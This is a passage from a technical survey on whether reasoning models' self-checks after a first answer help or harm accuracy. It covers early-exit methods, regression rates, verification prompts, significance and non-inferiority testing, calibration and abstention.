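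An example in the ThinkBrake paper supports this. In a geometry problem from AIME 2025, the model first interprets the figure correctly, then doubts its reading and reaches a false conclusion, where ThinkBrake stops it. In the uncut trace, the regression is temporary, because the model reflects further and corrects the mistake.

### Free-form questions and multiple choice

Caldarella and colleagues argue that early correct answers are not mostly lucky guesses. If they were, harmful overthinking should be most common on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest. But among questions that the model got right at some point in the trace, the share with harmful overthinking was 0.24 for free-form answers and 0.11 for multiple choice.

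This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, because blind guessing among four options can't explain a higher rate on questions without options.

It is weaker against other kinds of luck. A model forced to give a free-form answer usually has a few plausible candidates, such as an intermediate result or a small whole number, and any of them may be right before the reasoning supports it. The two groups also contain different questions. If the free-form ones are harder and have longer traces, the model ends wrong more often and the program forces more answers, both of which raise the harmful share. Multiple choice also hides some regressions, because a model whose reasoning has gone wrong can still pick the right option at the end. A fair comparison would give the model the same questions with and without options.

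The difference makes it unlikely that guessing among options produces the whole effect, but it doesn't show that further reasoning spoils 24% of sound answers.

### Tests that allow for luck

A stricter oracle can remove much of the effect of lucky guesses by requiring several correct answers at the same point. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, split traces at words such as "wait" and sampled ten short answers at each point. They accepted a stopping point only if all ten were correct. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly at a given point would pass this test about once in a thousand tries.

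One test used problems from the MATH training set that the model had failed in all four attempts. Stopping at the accepted point, with some pruning of the text before it, corrected 15.6% of the wrong responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7.8% of those from DeepScaleR-1.5B. In these cases, the model had been nearly certain of the right answer but did not give it as the final answer. It may not have switched to a wrong answer every time, because a response also counted as wrong if it reached the 8,192-token limit while re-checking a correct answer.

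*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* counts regressions directly in another 1.5-billion-parameter model, forcing answers far less often than once per line. Of 2,936 traces on 367 problems, 100 (3.4%) had a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one. The rate depends on how often answers are forced, but it stayed between 1% and 4% under other definitions of the final answer and at a higher sampling temperature.

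The paper also tests the effect of planted errors. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, a program inserted a sentence claiming that a recheck had produced a different one. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model gave the right answer only 32% of the time and the planted one 64% of the time. The paper concludes that the model should keep reasoning at such a point, because a program that looks only at the current answer would stop it just after the error, when that answer is usually wrong.

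Nguyen and colleagues measured regressions differently in their audit, which replayed stored traces under ten early-exit methods. Whenever one method stopped with a correct answer, they checked the answers other methods gave later in the same trace. The *continuation-error rate* is the share of those later answers that were wrong.

| Benchmark | Lowest rate among five models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
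| MATH-500 | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 6.0% | 13.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 6.0% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 3.1% | 20.6% |

The AIME rates are far below the 33.3% in *Thinking Past the Answer*. The models and exam years differ, but the choice of which earlier answer to compare with the final one probably matters more. The audit uses the answer at which some method stopped, so the model was usually fairly confident in it or had repeated it. *Thinking Past the Answer* counts any correct answer that appears during the reasoning, even if it appears only once.

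Chance still affects the audit's rates, especially on HaluEval, where every question is yes or no. A model that is guessing will follow a correct answer with a wrong one half the time. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so two answers from the same point in the reasoning can differ.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second test to separate real reversals from this decoding noise. They chose random exit points in each trace and had the model answer eight times at each one. If $\hat p_k$ is the share of correct answers at exit $k$ and there are $K$ exits, the average drop from an earlier exit to a later one is

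$$A = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k} \max(\hat p_j - \hat p_k,\, 0)$$

For example, a trace with three exits might give 4, 8 and 6 correct answers out of 8. Accuracy drops only between the second and third exits, by 25 points, so the average drop over the three pairs of exits is 8.3 points. But a model with a true 87.5% chance of being correct at both of those exits could easily produce 8 and 6. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the closest sequence of probabilities that never falls, simulated the drops that chance alone would produce from it, and subtracted them.

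The remaining drop averaged 1.169 percentage points, and the largest was 3.56 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. So further reasoning sometimes makes a correct answer less likely, and chance doesn't explain all of the drop. The effect is small, however, and average accuracy still rose as the traces went on. The 1.169-point average can't be used as $s$ in the identity because it covers all pairs of exits, including those where the model was never right.

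A forced answer can also change from right to wrong while the answer the model has written stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues read 40 traces with the help of GPT-6 Astra. They examined 56 reversals in the 14 traces whose forced answers alternated most between right and wrong. The written candidate stayed the same in 23 of these reversals and explicitly switched to another answer in only two. In another 14 traces, the forced answer became wrong and stayed wrong. The model visibly moved away from its earlier candidate in four of these traces and kept it in seven, and the other three were ambiguous.

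One clear case of reflection spoiling a right answer is a TruthfulQA question where the model at first accepts both A and B. It then raises a possible exception for trade secrets, rejects A, and settles on B alone, which is wrong. The error came from a new consideration, not from repeating a calculation.

The more careful estimates of the regression rate in mathematics roughly agree: 1.6 to 5.2% on MATH-500 in the audit, 3.4% in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, and at most 2.8% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, as implied by Kang and colleagues' accuracies. These estimates measure different quantities, but they suggest that a model loses a right answer a few times in a hundred. If $s$ is 3% and first-answer accuracy is 85%, regressions lower accuracy by about 2.6 points, and further reasoning raises accuracy overall once it repairs more than 17% of the wrong answers. The regression rate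 appears to be higher on factual questions and science, though luck inflates it more there.

### Verification in a separate call

A developer can also add a check after the model has replied by sending the problem and the attempted solution back to it. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, limiting the first attempt to 4,096 tokens. They then prompted the model to make at least two specific checks, such as substituting the answer back or solving by an independent route, and to keep its answer if every check passed or repair it otherwise.

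They compared verifying every attempt with *selective verification*, in which a small classifier predicts whether the second call would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The results on GSM8K depend almost entirely on whether the first attempt had finished:

| First attempt | Questions | No second call (%) | Always verify (%) | Selective verification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 1,281 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 95.7 |
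| Cut off at the token limit | 38 | 15.8 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| All | 1,319 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 94.5 |

In the bottom row, always verifying turned 1.25% of all answers from right to wrong and the same share from wrong to right, so accuracy didn't change.

On completed attempts, verification spoiled more answers than it repaired. The published figures imply that it spoiled a little over 1% of the right answers and repaired at most about 5% of the wrong ones. At 95.7% accuracy, the percentage of wrong answers repaired would have to be 22 times the percentage of right answers spoiled to keep accuracy from falling.

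Selective verification avoids the loss mainly by not sending finished attempts to a second call. It sent 3.0% of GSM8K attempts to that call, close to the 2.9% that had hit the token limit. Most of its gain therefore comes from finishing interrupted solutions, and allowing a longer first attempt achieves the same. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and no second call, the model scored 94.5% and used fewer tokens in total.

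The pattern on MATH-500 is similar. Always verifying raised accuracy from 59.0% to 75.5%, but the whole gain came from the 45% of first attempts that had been cut off. Among completed attempts, accuracy was 98.2% without a second call, 97.8% when always verifying, and 98.9% with selective verification. Selective verification got about two more questions right than making no second call.

The loss was larger on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where always verifying lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. The second call repaired about 7.5% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 7.8% of the right ones. Accuracy fell despite the nearly equal rates because there were three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

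The wording of the prompt also affects how often the model spoils right answers. On 2,000 MATH training problems, Dip and colleagues compared this prompt, which told the model to keep any answer that passed its checks, with one that told it to continue from the attempt, check every operation and revise the answer if needed. The two prompts repaired almost the same share of answers, 13.7% and 13.3%, but the second spoiled 2.35%, about twice the 1.2% spoiled by the first.

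These results apply only partly to reflection within a trace, because they come from separate calls. The prompt for a separate call always requires a check, whereas within a trace the model starts one only when the text so far makes that likely. Labelling the earlier work an "attempted solution" may also suggest that something is wrong with it. An advantage of the separate call for developers is that a program can skip it, or compare the two answers before accepting a change.

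The starting point also differs because Qwen3-4B is a reasoning model, so its completed first attempt already includes any checks in its trace. The 95.7% accuracy is measured after those checks, and the errors left for the second call are the ones the checks did not repair.

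## Why can a small average loss hide the value of checking?

Cutting Qwen3-8B's traces at the first detected answer lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points, and many other ways of shortening traces lowered it by less. An average loss can be small even when checking matters a lot for some answers, because it also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, which questions are in the test, and which checks a method removes.

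### The same loss counted in errors

An accuracy of 84.7% means that 15.3% of answers are wrong. When Kang and colleagues cut the traces, that share rose to 19.1%, so the model made a quarter more errors.

| Benchmark | Wrong with full trace (%) | Wrong after the cut (%) | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.9 | 22.1 | 23% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2 | 35.0 | 20% |
| AMC | 7.0 | 10.0 | 43% |
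| MATH-500 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 115% |
| OlympiadBench | 19.8 | 23.1 | 17% |

Accuracy fell most on AIME 2025, by 5.8 points, but errors rose by only a fifth. On MATH-500, accuracy fell 3.0 points, from 97.4% to 94.4%, and errors more than doubled. That increase matters when a task depends on many answers. If a task needs 20 right answers in a row and errors are independent, the chance of completing it falls from 59% at 97.4% accuracy per answer to 32% at 94.4%.

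Measuring a loss by the relative increase in errors can also exaggerate it. A rise from one wrong answer in a thousand to two doubles the errors but adds only one failure per thousand. On MATH-500, the doubling comes from 15 questions out of 500, and the program probably cut off some of those traces before the model had solved the problem. Whether 15 questions are a lot depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

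### Little left to repair

When nearly all first answers are right, even perfect checking adds little. Qwen3-8B's first answer was right on 92.2% of MATH-500 problems, so repairs could add at most 7.8 points. The actual gain divided by this maximum is a fairer measure of what checking contributes. The table gives this ratio for two models, using Kang and colleagues' scores for uncut traces.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: gain / maximum | DeepSeek-R1-0528: gain / maximum |
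|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5.2 / 7.8 (67%) | 3.2 / 4.8 (67%) |
| OlympiadBench | 7.6 / 27.3 (28%) | 4.2 / 21.6 (19%) |
| AMC | 1.2 / 8.4 (14%) | −0.6 / 3.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.9 / 32.1 (9%) | 0.4 / 14.2 (3%) |
| AIME 2024 | 0.4 / 18.3 (2%) | 0.4 / 10.4 (4%) |

On MATH-500, the text after the first answer eliminated two-thirds of the errors in both models, though some of these may have been incomplete answers that the model went on to finish. The effect is large, but accuracy rose by only three to five points because few first answers were wrong.

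The ceiling doesn't explain the results on AIME, where further reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by at most 2.9 points out of a possible 18 to 32. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of reasoning to describe one way this can happen. If reflection only finds fault with steps in the second half of a solution, the chance of starting with the right first step stays the same, even after a number of failed attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

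Still, the AIME results measure only the checks these models currently write, and better checks might achieve more. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) finds that reflection after an answer is mostly shallow self-monitoring, but that eliciting richer reflection corrected 69.3% of cases in which self-correction had failed. Simply trying again might also have fixed some of those cases.

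### Easy questions in the average

Suppose a test has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and checks help only on the hard ones.

| Questions | Right at the first answer | Right after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 900 easy | 891 | 891 |
| 100 hard | 50 | 75 |
| All 1,000 | 941 (94.1%) | 966 (96.6%) |

Removing the checks lowers the score by 2.5 points on average but by 25 points on the hard questions. A user who mostly asks hard questions would see a much larger drop than the published average.

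An average can hide even more when checking helps on some questions and hurts on others, because the gains and losses offset each other. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested prompted self-reflection on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. With some exceptions, reflection helped when most of the model's candidate answers were wrong and often hurt when half or more were right.

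*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found a similar pattern in models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely. In one extreme case, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 GSM8K questions, yet 9.1% of the questions went from right to wrong from the first version to the second, and 8.5% went the other way. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the share of questions whose result changed was typically about five times the net difference in accuracy.

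The best reply is that easy questions shrink the average loss without weakening the evidence for it. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare two versions of a model with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where one version is right and the other wrong. For a loss $\delta$ on $N$ questions, of which a share $p$ changed, the strength of the evidence is

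$$\delta\sqrt{N/p}$$

In the example above, this is $0.025\sqrt{1000/0.025} = 5$ for the whole test and $0.25\sqrt{100/0.25} = 5$ for the hard questions alone, so adding the 900 easy questions does not change it. A reader with the result for each question can therefore find the effect, but most papers on early exit report only averages. Kübler and colleagues also warn that many answers change between two runs of the same model, so a large number of changes does not by itself show harm.

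### Which checks a method removes

Confidence-based methods such as DEER mostly remove checks where the model already seems sure, so a small loss is weak evidence about the value of the checks they leave in place.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this selection matters. It studied re-checks of intermediate results, 85 to 95% of which only confirmed the earlier result. A small classifier detects a sentence that opens a re-check, and a program then inserts a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking". In one condition, the program does this for every re-check. In the other, it first finds the 30 most similar re-checks among about 10,000 past ones, and inserts the sentence only if more than 80% of those 30 had found no error. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

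| Model | All re-checks suppressed: accuracy change / tokens saved | Only those predicted useless: accuracy change / tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 / 11.4% | +0.5 / 8.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 / 11.0% | −0.9 / 7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 / 12.7% | +0.6 / 8.9% |

Keeping the more promising re-checks used only 3 to 4% of the original tokens but raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.3 points compared with suppressing them all. The last column covers only the re-checks that the program predicted would be useless, so it doesn't show that re-checks in general are useless.

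Full suppression may somewhat overstate the value of the checks, because the inserted sentence describes a result as correct when it could be wrong. The effect of selective suppression also varied between models and benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it lowered accuracy by 2.9 points for both R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and QwQ-32B but raised it by 2.3 points for Qwen3-8B.

Other evidence suggests the value of a check depends on where it occurs. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changes of direction midway through a trace usually didn't help, but that making the model reconsider when it was uncertain raised accuracy. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), when a check on an intermediate step led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%.

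An engineer can fairly reply that a stopping rule is meant to separate useful checks from useless ones. The savings are real and support the claim that models write many unnecessary checks, but they don't justify removing the necessary ones.

### When the stopping rule is itself a check

Some methods replace the model's checks with their own. Dynasor-CoT, for example, stops a trace only when several trial answers agree. If accuracy does not drop, checking may have been unnecessary, or a check that uses less compute may have been enough.

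Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. They call agreement among a model's answers *weak verification* and checks such as human inspection *strong verification*. Suppose weak verification gives each answer a calibrated score, so that, for example, 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 are right. The best policy then accepts answers that score above one threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and uses strong verification for the rest.

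Their cost formula implies a simple rule for answers that are probably right. If accepting a wrong answer costs $c$ times as much as a strong check, the strong check is worth skipping only when

$$c\,(1-W) < 1$$

With $c = 20$, this requires a score above 0.95, and with $c = 1{,}000$, a score above 0.999. The same check can therefore be worth running in a program that calculates drug doses but not in a homework helper.

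Agreement among trial answers from a single trace is a poor substitute for checking when that agreement isn't calibrated. For example, Liu and Wang's rule lost 39 points on MATH-500.

Substitution also can't explain all the savings. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a fixed token budget, which doesn't check anything, saved almost as many tokens as learned stopping rules under the same limit on losses. Comparing an agreement rule with one that stops at similar lengths but ignores agreement would show how much agreement contributes.

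### What thirty problems can show

A year of AIME has only 30 problems, so a model's score depends heavily on which problems the exam happens to include. The *standard error* measures how far a score typically lies from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for a score $p$ on $n$ questions. At 80% accuracy on 30 problems, it is

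$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} = 7.3 \text{ points}$$

Running each problem many times removes only part of this uncertainty. If the model makes $K$ attempts at each problem, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the model's success rate on a problem, which varies between problems, and $\sigma^2$ is the randomness of a single attempt. More attempts shrink only the second term. For example, a model might always solve 20 of the 30 problems and solve each of the other 10 in 40% of attempts. Its average is 80%, with a standard error of 7.3 points for one attempt per problem and 5.2 for 32 attempts. Further attempts hardly reduce the error, because another exam could easily have contained more of the harder problems. If the model instead solved some problems every time and the rest never,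 with the same 80% average, the standard error would stay at 7.3 points regardless of the number of attempts.

Averages over repeated runs can look more precise than they are. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), scores on 30 AIME problems, averaged over 32 attempts each, had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points between repetitions. That figure leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Averaging is still worthwhile because single runs vary much more. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between single runs of the same model.

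However, a good reply to the 7-point figure is that researchers who test an early exit usually run the full and shortened traces on the same problems, so a hard exam lowers both scores. The relevant standard error is therefore that of the difference between the scores, which is usually much smaller. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates it for typical pairs of models on HumanEval's 164 problems. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated attempts reduces it from 6 points to between 1 and 2.

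Even so, 30 problems is a small sample. Suppose a cut lowers the success rate from 100% to 50% on two problems and changes nothing on the other 28. The average loss is 3.3 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 8.

The MATH-500 result is clearer. With full traces, Qwen3-8B got 13 problems wrong, so cutting the traces could have corrected at most 13 answers. Since the net loss was 15, at most 28 correct answers became wrong. By McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 13, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 2.8% of the time. If fewer answers changed in each direction, the same net loss would be even less likely to be due to chance. The loss is therefore probably real, although it is only three percentage points.

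### Ruling out a loss

Papers sometimes justify shortening a trace by reporting no significant difference in accuracy. This means only that chance could explain the difference, as it often can in a small test.

In a *non-inferiority test*, researchers decide in advance the largest loss they would accept, called the *margin*, and the method passes only if the data rule out a larger one. Suppose the measured loss is 2 points and the confidence interval runs from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 5. The difference is not significant, but the method fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 because a loss of 4 or 5 points is still plausible. Testing on fewer questions makes non-inferiority harder to show, even though it makes a finding of no significant difference more likely.

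Singh uses a close relative, the equivalence test, which also rules out gains larger than the margin. His planning formula gives the number of questions needed for a margin $m$ when the two versions differ on a share $p_d$ of the questions:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

With this sample size, a non-inferiority test has an 80% chance of passing a method with no true loss and a 5% chance of passing one whose loss equals the margin. In Singh's data, $p_d$ is typically 7.7% on GSM8K, so a margin of 2 points requires about 1,200 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many. With 30 problems, one attempt at each and $p_d = 10\%$, the test could not support a margin smaller than about 14 points.

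Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had declared a margin for how much worse it could be. Some work on early exit does set such a margin. Dong and colleagues, for instance, capped lost questions at 5% before choosing their rules.

### When the average is what matters

The average loss may be the right measure for a developer whose model answers millions of questions and who pays for every token. If the questions resemble the test and all mistakes are about equally serious, it doesn't matter which questions the model gets wrong.

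The best choice of model can depend on the token limit. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, tested 30 models, all now old, under strict token limits. When allowed thousands of tokens, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 87.6% on MATH-500 and the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.0%. With only 200 tokens and the best prompt for each model, the ordinary model scored 60.4% and the reasoning model scored 44.6%.

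Saved tokens can also pay for more attempts. At Kang and colleagues' average lengths, ten cut attempts cost about as much as seven full ones. Suppose a full attempt at a hard question succeeds 10% of the time and a cut attempt 8%. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.90^7 = 52\% \quad\text{for full attempts,}\qquad 1 - 0.92^{10} = 57\% \quad\text{for cut ones}$$

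The cut attempts win on such questions as long as the cut preserves more than about 70% of the success rate.

The requirement is stricter if a vote has to settle the answer. Suppose there are only two plausible answers and a full attempt is right 70% of the time. A majority vote of seven full attempts is then right 87% of the time. Ten cut attempts, with ties broken by a coin toss, do equally well if each is right 68% of the time, but the vote is right only 83% of the time if each is right 65% of the time. In this case, the extra attempts make up for a loss of two percentage points per attempt, but not five. Voting also moves some of the checking outside the trace, as with NoThinking, because it compares answers.

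### Removing checks at random

An experiment could measure the value of checking more directly:

1. The model writes each trace up to its first candidate answer.
2. A random draw decides whether the verification passages that follow stay in or come out.
3. The model gives its final answer, with enough tokens to finish.
4. The researchers score traces with right and wrong first answers separately.

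The random draw matters because models may check more when they are unsure. Simply comparing traces with many checks to traces with few would confuse the effect of the checks with the difficulty of the questions.

Separate scores show how the checks affect repairs and regressions. Imagine 1,000 questions, with 850 right first answers and 150 wrong ones, and suppose running every question under both conditions gave these results:

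| First answer | Outcome | Checks kept | Checks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (150) | Ends right | 45 | 15 |
| Right (850) | Ends wrong | 13 | 4 |

The checks correct 30 more wrong answers and make 9 more right answers wrong, a net gain of 21, or 2.1 points. The average loss from removing them would look small, even though they triple the share of wrong answers the model corrects.

If each trace runs under only one condition, such an experiment needs about 60 wrong first answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repairs from 10% to 30%. Qwen3-8B gives only 39 wrong first answers in total on MATH-500, so the experiment would need about 1,500 questions of similar difficulty.

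Removing a check is also difficult because the model may write it again. Long and colleagues found that a weak instruction such as "No need to check" could lead to repeated attempts to check. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) offers one solution, generating new continuations until the content of the removed sentence no longer appears. The number of attempts this takes measures the sentence's *resilience*, and the change in the output once that content is gone measures its *effect*.

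Nobody appears to have published this exact experiment, although several studies include parts of it. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gives models shortened traces and separates the questions they get wrong without any reasoning from those they get right, but it removes all the text after each cut, not just the checks. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) removes about half of a trace's steps at random, without singling out checks.

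Studies of individual steps have mixed results. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) finds that many steps, including some self-verification steps, barely affect the answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) finds that sentences for planning or managing uncertainty matter more than those for calculation. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the model's answer never changed during 1,704 steps flagged as empty continuation. But if the detector flagged those steps partly because the answer was stable, this result follows from how the steps were chosen.

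Work on software agents shows why wrong first attempts should be scored separately. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their work after nearly every complete attempt. When a check correctly exposed an error, they fixed it 49% of the time on average, with rates from 24% to 76% depending on the model. A small gain from checking can therefore also mean that the agent found the error but failed to fix it.

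## Do the checks serve any purpose that accuracy scores miss?

A check that doesn't change the answer could still complete the argument for it, help calibrate the model's confidence, or give a reader of the trace a reason to trust the result.

### Support for the answer

In their audit of early exits, Nguyen and colleagues also measured whether the reasoning left after a cut supported the answer. They gave a judge model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the question, reference information, the retained trace and the answer, and had it assign a score from 10 to 100. They compared four methods with full traces on four models and four benchmarks, sampling correct and wrong answers separately.

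Correct answers scored lower with early exit than with full traces in 63 of the 64 comparisons. The table shows the average score of correct answers with full traces, followed by the change under DEER.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.2 / −18.9 | 88.4 / −5.6 | 89.4 / −10.3 | 88.8 / −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.9 / −3.6 | 90.2 / −6.5 | 95.8 / −10.7 | 90.8 / −10.3 |
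| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.2 / −4.5 | 93.8 / −7.2 | 93.1 / −7.5 | 93.7 / −27.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.2 / −5.6 | 66.8 / −3.9 | 89.1 / −5.9 | 87.2 / −23.5 |

Across DEER, DTSR-1 and the entropy-based method EntroCut, the losses were mostly 4 to 17 points on LiveCodeBench, 5 to 13 on MMLU-Pro and 10 to 32 on TruthfulQA. On GPQA-Diamond they ranged from 2 to 20, depending mainly on the model. The losses may be largest on TruthfulQA because a model can be confident in a factual answer before writing any argument for it. TERMINATOR's losses varied far more, and one reached 73 points.

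These losses may have occurred because the early exit cut off part of the derivation, so they don't show that the checks provided the missing support. The judge attributed 39% of the scores below 50 under DEER, and 72% under TERMINATOR, to an insufficient derivation. In the rolls example, the first line already justifies 408, and recomputing it adds no new step to the argument.

Full traces had the same weaknesses. Of their low-scoring outputs, 36% had an insufficient derivation and 49% contradicted the final answer. R1-Qwen3-8B's correct programs averaged only 66.8 points even with full traces.

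The judge has limits too. It may score longer text higher, and it may not have given credit for reasoning that the model moved into its reply. It scored no mathematics benchmark, although most of the evidence about checking comes from mathematics. Its scores also don't show whether the written argument produced the answer.

Early exits usually lower the scores of wrong answers more than right ones. Under DEER, this happened in 14 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, so the gap between the two usually widened. Longer reasoning therefore also made wrong answers look better supported, at least to this judge.

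### Answers that outlive their support

In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) found a much larger gap between answers and their support when they damaged a model's memory of its trace. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a *key-value (KV) cache*. Compressing the cache saves memory by discarding most of these results or storing them less precisely.

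Ai and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write a full trace, compressed the cache for that trace, and let the model continue to its answer. Most compression methods kept the cached entries of only 256 tokens. A judge model then marked whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was fully correct.

On GPQA-Diamond, a method called LagKV left accuracy almost unchanged, at 57.9% compared with 57.7% for the full cache. But the share of correct answers whose reasoning was not fully correct rose from 42.3% to 90.2%. (It was 40.8% when the model answered without a trace, so on these multiple-choice questions even an intact trace did little for the support.)

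On AIME, accuracy fell under every method that discards tokens, so Ai and colleagues also examined just the problems where the full and compressed versions gave the same correct answer and the original reasoning was sound. The reasoning became faulty in 64.8% of these cases with SnapKV, which discards tokens, and in 4.2% with KIVI, which keeps every token at lower precision.

This experiment is only an analogy for early exit. The compression happened after the model had written the whole trace, including the checks, and it could discard parts of the derivation as easily as parts of a check. An early exit leaves the model's memory of everything before the cut intact. The experiment shows that support can be lost while accuracy stays stable, but not that removing checks causes that loss.

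### Stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers usually sort $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ by stated confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

A model that says 90% every time and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

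The best evidence that reflection helps comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They had GPT-4.1 edit traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, removing alternatives and backtracking and keeping only what led directly to the final answer. The model then read the edited trace and stated its answer and confidence. Two sets of factual questions gave these results:

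| Trace | TriviaQA: accuracy / ECE | NonambigQA: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% / 0.042 | 49.1% / 0.195 |
| Hedges such as "maybe" removed | 72.6% / 0.109 | 50.0% / 0.262 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 73.1% / 0.161 | 50.0% / 0.341 |
| No trace | 69.7% / 0.150 | 45.7% / 0.359 |

Removing the text raised accuracy slightly but made calibration about as poor as with no trace at all, a loss that accuracy scores don't measure. In one of the traces, the model's answer stays "Cleisthenes" throughout, but its confidence rises when it recalls a supporting fact, falls when it considers Pericles, and rises again when it rejects him.

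Part of the effect may come from tone, because an edited trace reads like an argument without doubts. Removing only the hedges also made the model overconfident, but the model more reliably gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Removing the alternatives made it worse at this, which suggests that they carried real information. The edit also removed alternatives that came before any answer, so the result is not specific to checks made after an answer.

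When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of the trace to force more reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve further.

Other studies found that longer reasoning can make models overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of reasoning effort. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose more than accuracy did.

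The improvement on GPQA may not reflect better judgement. If a model always claims 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 60% to 70% cuts its calibration error from 0.30 to 0.20 without changing how it judges its answers. Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment avoids this problem because accuracy barely changed.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. For these questions, the calibration error is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort, so further reasoning had made the models more confident in mistakes that it didn't fix.

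*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) likewise reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with larger thinking budgets. But the model's task was to guess how confident climate scientists were in a statement, rather than to judge its own answer. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, so a model's stated confidence seems to partly reflect how much difficulty it is having.

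The kind of check may matter more than the amount. Mei and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model read a finished trace and reassess the confidence in its answer. A neutral prompt slightly worsened calibration on average. Prompts that asked for flaws improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### Declining to answer

If the question about the rolls left out how many go in each box, the right response would be to say that the number is missing. Ordinary accuracy benchmarks contain almost no such questions, so they can't show whether reflection helps a model notice missing information.

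So far, checking seems to help models notice a missing premise but not act on it. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) reports that traces often explicitly identify the missing premise, but the model then invents an assumption and answers anyway. In the rolls example, the model might write that the question doesn't give the number of rolls per box, assume 24, and answer 408. The note doesn't change the answer, but it could be a reader's only warning that the answer depends on a guess.

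Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make models better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained less well than the models they came from. With larger reasoning budgets, the model s1.1 became more accurate on answerable questions, but its ability to abstain stayed flat on one benchmark and got worse on another.

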